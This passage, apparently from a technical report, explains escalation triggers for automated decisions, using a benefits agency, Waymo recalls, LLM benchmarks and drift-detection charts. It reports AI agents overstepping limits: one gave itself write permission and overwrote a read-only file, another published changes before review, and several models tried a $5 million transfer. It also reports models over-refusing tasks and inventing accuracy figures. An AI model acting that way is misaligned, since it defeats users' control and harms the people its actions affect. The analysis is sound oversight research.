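It is often reasonable to assume that parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies wear out independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failure for software. They had 27 programs written separately from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs failed on average on only 0.07% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on no more than about 170 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson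 counted 1,255 such inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and that other researchers confirmed the finding.

Programs may fail on the same inputs because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which can make programs fail together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose a tenth of the agency's claims are hard, each of three models gets 10% of the hard claims wrong, and none gets an easy claim wrong. Each model then has an overall error rate of 1%. Even if the models err independently within the hard claims, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of those and on 0.28% of all claims. That is more than nine times the 0.03% that the agency would calculate from the overall error rate if it assumed that errors were independent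 across all claims.

Engineers cannot find out whether very reliable programs fail independently just by testing them for longer. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, yet if it assumed the failures were independent, the system would be over 300 times less reliable than it believed.

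Language models seem to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. Newer models may differ, but this trend gives little reason to assume that their errors are independent.

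Disagreement between models can still be useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. This works best when there are many possible wrong answers. The agency's models can only grant or refuse a claim, so any two that are wrong about it will agree. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining separately built programs improves reliability, but by much less than if their failures were independent. An agency that wants to rely on a vote should therefore measure how often its models are wrong together on claims that people have checked.

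### The Waymo recalls of 2026

A driverless car is supposed to begin a fallback when it leaves its operating domain, but its software first has to detect that it has left. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars entering closed freeway work zones in April and May. The six in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp. The seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, all on 18 May.

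The recall report attributes the problem to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It mentions no broken sensor or computer. It describes cars driving at speed in construction zones, which suggests that no fallback began. If the software did not recognise a zone, nothing could trigger a fallback. If it recognised the zone but prioritised another hazard, it had the signal it needed and responded wrongly. A hardware test would have found nothing wrong in either case.

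The report estimates that 100% of the 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect of a systematic failure. A vote among the seven cars in the Bay Area would have been unanimous, so it would not have revealed the defect.

Another Waymo recall, in May, concerned a different weakness, in which the software detected a danger but responded too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. This is probably easier to fix, because engineers can strengthen the response without improving recognition.

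In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise work zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible degraded mode, but its trigger depends on the kind of recognition that had failed. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. If those changes use road agencies' schedules, they provide a more independent signal, because a schedule does not depend on what the car's cameras can see. The Phoenix closures were all planned in advance, so a complete schedule could have kept the cars out, though it would not cover lanes that a crew closes after a crash.

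The June repair did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

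Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision involving a car that had followed a police officer's directions at a junction. Something had briefly hidden the officer from view before the collision. A hidden officer and an absent one can look the same to a camera, so the software has to keep track of whether someone was directing traffic. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

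Regulators can use the rate of rare errors to help decide when a repair has worked. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November amount to one every 4.6 days. If an update made no difference and incidents came at random, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of going 14 days without one. To be 95% confident that an update had helped at all, California's DMV would need at least two weeks without an incident, at the same amount of freeway driving. To be equally confident that it had cut the rate by a factor of ten, the DMV would need about 140 days. The wait would be longer if incidents came in clusters, like the three cars that entered one closure on 5 November, or if fewer cars were tested, which is likely while California requires a trained specialist in each one on its freeways.

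## Triggers for a single decision

The benefits agency's audit finds some of the model's mistakes, but only after the decisions have gone out. To stop a mistake before then, the agency needs a trigger that works on a single claim. The oldest such trigger for statistical models is the **reject option**, which lets a model hand over a case instead of answering it. The standard rule for using it goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of a check.

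Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a review. If the model decides, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a caseworker who never makes mistakes decides instead, the cost is *c*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

At the agency, an error costs as much as 20 reviews, so the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on a claim, the expected cost of error is two reviews, so a caseworker should decide the claim. At 98%, the expected cost is 0.4 of a review, so the model should decide.

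The rule never triggers a review if reviews cost too much. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that when there are two possible answers, a review has to cost less than half as much as an error, because even a coin toss is right half the time. The agency's probability estimates need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

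Different mistakes can have different confidence thresholds. If a wrong refusal were 40 times as bad as having to review a claim, and a wrong grant 10 times as bad, the model would need 97.5% confidence to refuse a claim and 90% to grant one.

Real caseworkers make mistakes too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for a reviewer who is right with probability *q*. Escalating now costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, so the rule becomes

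*p* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

If caseworkers get 2% of claims wrong, the agency's threshold falls to 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. For a claim at 94%, the model's expected cost is 1.2 reviews and the caseworker's is 1.4, so the claim should stay with the model. However, the caseworkers' error rate must be measured on the claims they receive, which are the hard ones. If they get 6% of these wrong, the threshold drops to 0.89.

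In Shaikh's work, the reviewer is a stronger AI model that can take over partway through a task. In a test with a small coding model and a larger one, escalating midway gave better results at the same cost than checking finished answers.

### When the confidence is wrong

In practice, the agency has to estimate *p*, and the rule works only if its estimates are **well calibrated**, meaning, for example, that 90% of the claims made with 90% confidence are right.

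Suppose that on 100 claims a day the model reports 96% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. With the threshold at 0.93, the model decides them all and gets ten wrong, which is equivalent to 200 reviews. Caseworkers would have done 100 reviews and made two errors, equivalent to 140 reviews in total. Reporting too little confidence also leads to worse results. If the model reports 92% confidence but is right 98% of the time, caseworkers review all 100 claims, for the same total of 140, when the model's two errors would have been equivalent to 40.

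If a model overstates its chances of being right by six percentage points, a threshold of 0.93 is in effect 0.87. According to the survey on the reject option, Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates. One remedy is to correct the scores using cases that people have checked. Another is to choose the threshold by experiment, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does for content moderation. Its method assigns a cost to reviewers' time, based on their hourly rate, and to the mistakes that get through, then picks the threshold using posts set aside for the purpose.

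Either way, the agency needs checked claims from near the threshold. With 400 of them, it could measure the model's accuracy there to within about two percentage points. Its random audit would collect these slowly because most claims are not near the threshold, so the agency should audit a larger share of claims just above it. Below the threshold, caseworkers already decide the claims, so the agency only has to record what the model would have done.

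### Where a confidence estimate comes from

The easiest signal to obtain is the probability that the model itself produces. Many classifiers output a probability for each possible answer, and a language model has one for each word or part of a word it writes. These probabilities can identify claims that the model cannot clearly decide. They work less well when the model has learned something false, and Shaikh calls "confidently wrong" predictions the main way this kind of escalation fails. For example, a model that has learned the wrong rule for self-employed people may apply it with 99% confidence.

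An agency can also ask a language model how sure it is. As *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues, the reply is more generated text, and it reflects how people express confidence more than how often they are right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models' stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100% regardless of their accuracy. Newer models may do better, but an agency that needs to distinguish 92% from 96% should first test whether its model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

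A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. For written answers, semantic entropy first groups the replies by meaning, so that two wordings of the same answer count as agreement. If ten runs on one claim give seven grants and three refusals, the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. If all ten runs refuse, it is zero. This method detects inconsistent answers, but a mistake that the model makes every time also scores zero.

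Detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure how far a case is from the training data, regardless of the model's answer. They could flag a claim from someone with an unusual kind of income, even if the model is confident about it. But they could also flag a claim because its postcode is new, which is probably harmless, and miss a hard claim that looks ordinary.

### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** turns any of these scores into a list of plausible answers with a statistical guarantee. For the benefits model, it would work like this:

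1. The agency collects claims whose right decisions it knows and that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, it calculates how implausible the model found the right decision.
3. It sets a cut-off that covers, say, 95% of those scores.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every decision that falls within the cut-off.

The list can contain "grant", "refuse", both or neither. The natural trigger is to escalate every claim whose list does not contain exactly one decision. If new claims resemble the checked ones, the list will contain the right decision at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce more lists with both decisions.

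That 95% covers all claims, so the model can be less accurate on the ones it decides alone. Out of 2,000 claims, 95% coverage allows about 100 lists that omit the right answer. If 200 lists contain both answers, they must include the right one, so all 100 misses could fall among the 1,800 claims the model decides alone. That would be an error rate of 5.6%. To keep it at 2%, the agency would need coverage of about 98.2%.

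The guarantee is also an average over all claimants. If 90% of claimants had 97% coverage and the remaining 10% had 77%, overall coverage would still be 95%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that exact coverage for every kind of case is generally impossible without strong assumptions or uselessly long lists. A practical compromise is to guarantee coverage separately for each of a few groups chosen in advance.

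Drift can remove the guarantee, because new cases no longer resemble the checked ones. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured this on eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, set the cut-offs on data from February to July, and tested on later data. The target was 90% coverage. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 percentage points on three.

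On the tasks where performance dropped most, the models had become more confident in their answers, so a confidence threshold would have escalated fewer cases as errors increased. Standard tests for changes in the data didn't help either, because they detected a change in all eight tasks and their results barely correlated with the size of the drop. The drop was more closely related to how heavily a model relied on a single input, which engineers can measure before deployment. This measure worked as a warning sign for gradient-boosted trees, but much less well for other types of model.

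### Whether escalation would help

A risky claim is not always worth escalating. If a payslip is missing, a caseworker may be no better able to decide than the model, and asking the claimant for the payslip would be more useful.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They replayed tasks up to a chosen point and tried each option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, handing over was best in 46% of the situations with a predicted failure risk above 70%, and quitting was best in 48%. Better calibration cannot separate these two groups, because it changes the predicted risks but keeps the cases in the same order. Cutting the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 did not improve the decisions based on it.

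Training the monitor to predict the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure did help. With everything else unchanged, the average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.513 to 0.094. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, the value-based monitor handed over 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for a risk-based one, and more tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the method helps mainly where the expert can rescue some cases and not others.

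In **learning to defer**, developers train a system to pass cases to a human expert where the expert tends to do better than the model. The system learns this from past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's decision. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, found that a reject option that ignores the human decision-maker may add very little.

The method's requirements are hard to meet. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists recorded expert decisions and stable conditions among its assumptions, so a change in how the experts behave would need a different analysis. At the agency, a new team of caseworkers or a new training course could make the rule outdated. Choosing either the expert or the model can also waste information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the model has a patient's vital signs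 and the doctor can take an oral history. Adding what the doctor learns to the model's data can give a better answer than the doctor or the model could alone.

### Language models that decide when to escalate

An organisation can also leave the choice to the language model, as happens by default whenever an agent acts without asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make that choice in *Act or Escalate?* (April 2026).

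The main tasks came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. A fifth task, used as a side check, posed moral dilemmas about driverless cars, and the models tested on it escalated most cases.

In each test, the model first received a case and an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. It then chose between acting on the prediction and escalating to a person. By varying the accuracy figure, the researchers could estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

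The thresholds ranged from about 53% to more than 100%. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B escalated least readily, with thresholds of roughly 53% and 56%. Qwen3.5-397B was at 81%, Mistral Small 24B at 85%, GPT-5-nano at 91% and Llama 4 Maverick at 92%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, meaning the fitted line predicted escalation more than half the time even when the accuracy figure was 100%. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold.

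The basic prompt gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an agency that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to get better answers could lower its threshold by 38 percentage points without knowing it. Claims with a 60% chance of being right might then go out without review, each at an expected cost equal to that of eight reviews.

The researchers also ran the tests without the accuracy figure to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick and both Mistral models were overconfident in most conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were mostly underconfident. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's overall self-estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points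 too high in one toxic-comment condition.

In the next tests, the prompt stated that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often two of the models then chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
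| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked better still. The training examples showed how to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every task, including the film task, which was not in its training data.

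This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, which is the hardest part of the problem. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. The training had taught it to use a probability but not to estimate one. The benefits agency couldn't supply a reliable accuracy figure for each new claim unless it had already solved the calibration problem.

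DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they tested few models, only yes-or-no choices, and fixed costs that everyone knows. They also treated people's past decisions as the right answers, so approving a loan counted as correct if a lender had approved it, whether or not the borrower repaid.

### Do newer models escalate better?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. An agent could resolve these problems only by asking a simulated colleague the right questions. The leading models of April 2026 solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when given complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out for themselves what to ask.

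By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80 in the ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and Grok 4.7 scored 76, while GPT-5.4 scored below 10. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper and 38 in the ranking. But the gap between old and new models is too large for that to be the main explanation. Training can also improve this skill directly. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, even in a field it had not trained on.

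However, newer versions do not always rank higher. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks below Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below GPT-5.5. An organisation therefore has to test each new version before relying on it to ask for help.

On factual questions, too, the model that knows the most is not necessarily the best at admitting ignorance. Because most benchmarks reward guessing, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or more than half of those it did not get right. For two Gemini 4 models, that share is only 4%. For unsupervised work, an agency might reasonably prefer a model that knows less but declines to answer when it doesn't know.

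It is less clear whether models hold back when an action would be harmful. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead in one version of each task and stop or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool. It must get both versions right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The study, published in July 2026, does not cover the newest models, but it found little connection between solving tasks and knowing when to stop, so greater ability alone may not fix this.

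### Triggers that need no confidence estimate

Liu and colleagues also found that the models were no more careful when a mistake would have an effect beyond the conversation. The models declined 63% of the tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of those that only asked for information. In one simulation, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

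Designers can attach the trigger to the action instead of to the model's confidence. A rule that a person must approve every deletion, payment above a limit or termination of benefits works the same way whether the model is 60% or 99% sure. Ordinary software should enforce the rule. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that published changes to a shared repository before its user had reviewed them. Another agent agreed to leave a read-only file alone, then gave itself permission to write to it and overwrote it. In the second case, an instruction in a prompt would not have been enough, and the read-only setting did not protect the file because the agent could change it.

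The cost formula does not fully justify such rules. If caseworkers are right 98% of the time, the threshold can never rise above 0.98, so the formula would have a 99% accurate model decide alone even when a mistake would be terrible. But 99% accuracy is hard to verify for rare, serious cases, because there are few of them to check. The agency could also end someone's benefits only if the model and the caseworker both agree. If the model were wrong 1% of the time and the caseworker 2%, and their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong in 0.02% of cases. As with a vote between models, the real figure would be higher, and the caseworker would have to decide before seeing the model's answer.

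A request from the person affected is another trigger that needs no estimate. Claimants know things about their lives that are not in the file, so their requests can catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence and that no score flags. This trigger works only for people who know they can ask and have the time and energy to do it, so it should supplement the other triggers.

### Unequal escalation

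A single confidence threshold can send some groups to review much more often than others. Suppose 200 of the agency's 2,000 daily claims come from self-employed people. If the model's confidence falls below the threshold for 60 of those claims and 140 of the other 1,800, then 30% of self-employed people's claims go to review, compared with about 8% of everyone else's.

Models commonly have less data on small groups and are less certain about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, which tend to be the minorities that fairness rules are meant to protect. Reviewing these cases can itself do harm. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a delayed loan, which may be a heavy burden for a poorer applicant who would have repaid it.

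Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that withholding uncertain predictions from human decision-makers can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, even when the threshold is the same for everyone. For example, two loan applicants with similar finances could go through different processes because the model was trained on data from fewer people like one of them.

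Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. The model refers requests with a high risk of fraud to staff. The trigger is suspected fraud rather than the model's uncertainty about its answer, but the question about thresholds is the same. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet staff were no more likely to reject their requests. It also reports that referrals for some age groups were more frequent and less often correct. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending watchdog, identifies these as the groups aged 45 and over and adds that the people affected were more likely to have to find extra evidence.

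DWP concluded there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It pointed out that a person makes every decision to decline, that the model is about three times as effective as random checks at finding fraud, and that the median delay for legitimate requests was one day. It also promised to retrain the model. The first two points are fair, but the median doesn't show how long the longest delays were, and a one-day delay matters more to someone who has asked for an advance than to most people.

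Defenders of a single threshold reply that unequal abstention rates can reflect differences in difficulty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied a model that predicts pupils' answers to maths questions. The model abstained at nearly equal rates for boys and girls, but on 15% to 18% of cases for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the difference between year groups to harder questions rather than unfairness.

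This is a good reply if it is true, and an organisation can check it by looking at how often reviewers overturn the model's proposed decisions. If caseworkers overturn 15% in both groups, the extra reviews for self-employed people are correcting mistakes. If they overturn 15% for other claimants but only 3% for the self-employed, the model is underconfident about the self-employed, and the extra reviews delay their claims for little benefit. The comparison works best on claims just below the threshold, because the groups may also differ in how many very doubtful claims they have. DWP's figures fit the second case for the age groups that the model referred more often but less often correctly. They do not fit it for non-UK nationals, because staff rejected their referred requests about as often as those of UK nationals.

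The opposite error, overconfidence about a group, is harder to see. The model escalates too few of that group's claims and gets more of the rest wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can widen gaps in accuracy between groups while improving average accuracy. Abstaining worked better for models that were already equally accurate across groups. The agency should therefore calibrate the model's confidence separately for each large group and audit by group the claims that the model decides alone.

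*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that escalates both uncertain decisions and those that look discriminatory. On reoffending data, a broader definition of "unfair" reduced the differences in error rates between groups more than a strict one did. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the human decision-maker every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions, since people often follow a model's advice when it is wrong.

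None of these changes shortens the wait for claimants whose cases do need human review. The agency could make the wait less harmful by sending an interim payment with every escalation, so that self-employed claimants, who are four times as likely to face review, are not more likely to miss the rent as a result.

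## Triggers for the whole system

Lee's supply-chain study showed that a model can become more confident as it gets worse, so a confidence threshold may not reveal the decline. The benefits agency therefore needs triggers for the whole model as well as for individual claims.

If the extra errors share a feature that staff can recognise, such as a missing payslip, the agency can send claims with that feature to caseworkers and keep the model running for the rest. The agency has to restrict or replace the model when wrong decisions look just like right ones, or when there are more doubtful claims than caseworkers can handle. The evidence for this is usually a rate, which takes time to measure.

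### Four kinds of evidence

| What staff monitor | What it can reveal | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Broken data feeds, new kinds of claimant | Hours or days | Changes in the right answer to the same claim |
| Outputs | Jumps in refusals, escalations or confidence | Hours or days | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Confirmed errors | A real loss of accuracy | Days to years | Rare errors, and mistakes the checkers share |
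| Complaints, appeals and staff overrides | Errors that people notice | Days to months | Errors in people's favour, and people who stay silent |

The population stability index is a common measure of change in the inputs. Staff divide an input such as income into bands and compare each band's share of recent claims with its share of the training data. For each band, they multiply the difference between the two shares by the logarithm of their ratio, then add up the results. The usual alarm level is 0.2. If the share of self-employed claimants doubled from 10% to 20%, the index would be only 0.08, so the agency would get no alarm even if its model handled these claims badly.

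Small samples cause the opposite problem. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, with no drift. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 it did so on 29 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Another detector, MMD, gave hardly any false alarms but missed nearly all the changes Singh introduced. The agency can avoid the small-sample problem by using all 2,000 claims a day, because monitoring inputs does not require knowing the right decisions.

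Confirmed errors are the most direct evidence, but they can arrive very late. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) compared ways of monitoring hospitals for failing implants. A chart that recorded only whether each implant had failed within a year signalled about a year later than charts that used each failure as it happened. The agency's audit avoids most of this wait because its staff can work out the right decision on a claim straight away.

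Complaints can reveal more errors than an audit. Suppose half of the model's 36 daily errors are wrong refusals and a fifth of those claimants appeal. The agency would then receive three or four justified appeals a day, compared with the two errors its audit finds, though the appeals would arrive weeks later. Hospitals can get a faster signal from how often staff override a model's advice. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends monitoring this rate.

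### How clinical models have deteriorated

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

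The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. A limit on the share of patients with alerts might have prompted the decision sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had stayed between 9% and 10% for eight weeks, then reached 15% two weeks after the first case.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed attention. But even accurate alerts can overwhelm nurses, so a hospital can reasonably base a trigger on the number of alerts alone.

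Changes in records can also make a model perform worse. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that new diagnosis codes introduced during the pandemic reduced the performance of models trained on the earlier codes. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, found that signals from staff workflow were more consistently associated with deterioration than changes in the patient population were. It also found that calibration tended to fail early, which matters for any system that escalates cases based on the model's confidence.

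Some systems deteriorate slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on records from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 intensive-care patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and gave seven more false positives among the other 89. A hospital that compared each month only with the month before would probably never have noticed the decline.

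A model can also perform poorly from the start. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation in which the Epic model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while generating alerts on 18% of hospitalisations. A hospital that used the model's first few months as its baseline might have seen no deterioration. The baseline for a trigger should therefore be the performance that justified using the system, and it should change only with approval.

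### False alarms from repeated tests

A single ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the agency tests each day's audit separately, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing the running total every day also raises the probability, but more slowly, because each total includes the data from the one before.

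The agency could make each test stricter. To keep the probability of a false alarm at 5% over a year of separate daily tests, it would react only to a day with ten or more errors among the 100 checked claims. A model whose error rate had doubled to 4% would have such a day about once every five months. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains that the same correction is too conservative for a running total because it ignores the overlap between tests.

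A **control chart** plots a measure over time against limits that staff set beforehand. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, usually has limits three standard deviations from the normal level. In the agency's audit, the normal level is two errors a day and the standard deviation is 1.4, so seven errors in a day would trigger an alarm. Chance alone would cause an alarm about once in eight months, and the chart would take nine days on average to detect a doubling of the error rate. But it treats each day separately, so even two weeks of five errors a day would not trigger it.

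Two other charts combine evidence from different days. An EWMA chart plots a moving average in which recent results count most, while a CUSUM chart adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) compared both with the Shewhart chart, setting each to give about one false alarm in 14,400 patients. When the rate of an event rose from 1% to 2%, the Shewhart chart detected the change after 1,000 patients, EWMA after 990 and CUSUM after 750.

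CUSUM isn't always the fastest method. In simulations of unnecessary bone scans, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found that EWMA detected a change after 5.5 quarters, CUSUM after 6.7 and a Shewhart chart after 23. EWMA and CUSUM are both much better than a chart with no limits to show the role of chance. In one review that Neuburger and colleagues cite, only 6% of 1,488 charts used by English hospital boards had such limits.

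### A CUSUM for the benefits agency

**CUSUM**, short for "cumulative sum", needs two error rates chosen in advance, one normal and one unacceptable. With rates of 2% and 4%, it works like this:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each wrong decision found in the audit adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693.
3. Each right decision changes the score by ln(0.96/0.98), which subtracts 0.0206.
4. If the score falls below zero, it goes back to zero.
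5. If the score passes a threshold, the alarm sounds.

With 100 checks a day, the evidence lowers the score by an average of 0.63 a day at an error rate of 2% and raises it by 0.79 at 4%. Without step 4, months of good results would push the score so low that a later deterioration could go unnoticed.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer **detection delay**. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a standard approximation for the delay:

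delay in checks ≈ ln(*A*) / *D*.

Here *A* is the average number of checks between false alarms, and *D* is the average rise in the score per check after the change, which is 0.00793. If the agency accepts one false alarm a year, *A* is 36,500 and the delay is about 1,320 checks, or 13 days. The model decides 1,800 claims a day, so the higher error rate adds 36 wrong decisions a day, or about 480 before the alarm. With 400 checks a day, *A* rises to 146,000. Detection then takes about 1,500 checks, or just under four days, and the model makes about 135 additional wrong decisions before the alarm.

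These figures are cautious because the approximation becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. It sets the threshold at ln(36,500), or 10.5, which would actually give less than one false alarm a century. The more exact formula in *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) shows that a threshold of about 5.25 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year. Detection then takes about 560 checks, or less than six days, during which the system makes about 200 additional wrong decisions. With 400 checks a day, detection takes less than two days, with about 65 additional wrong decisions. Neuburger and colleagues' results also suggest that the approximation is too pessimistic, since it predicts a delay of about 2,450 patients where their chart needed 750.

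Both calculations assume that the audit is a random sample, that auditors find the right answer the same day, and that the error rate jumps straight to 4%. A rise to only 3% would take about 17 days to detect, even with the lower threshold. In that time it would cause about 300 additional wrong decisions, more than a jump to 4% would cause before it was detected.

Going from 100 to 400 checks a day prevents about 135 wrong decisions each time the model deteriorates. At the agency's rate of 20 reviews per error, that is worth 2,700 reviews. But the larger audit requires 300 extra reviews every day. Unless the model deteriorates at least every nine days, the agency would do better to keep the smaller audit and expand it when the score starts to climb.

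### Tests that stay valid at every look

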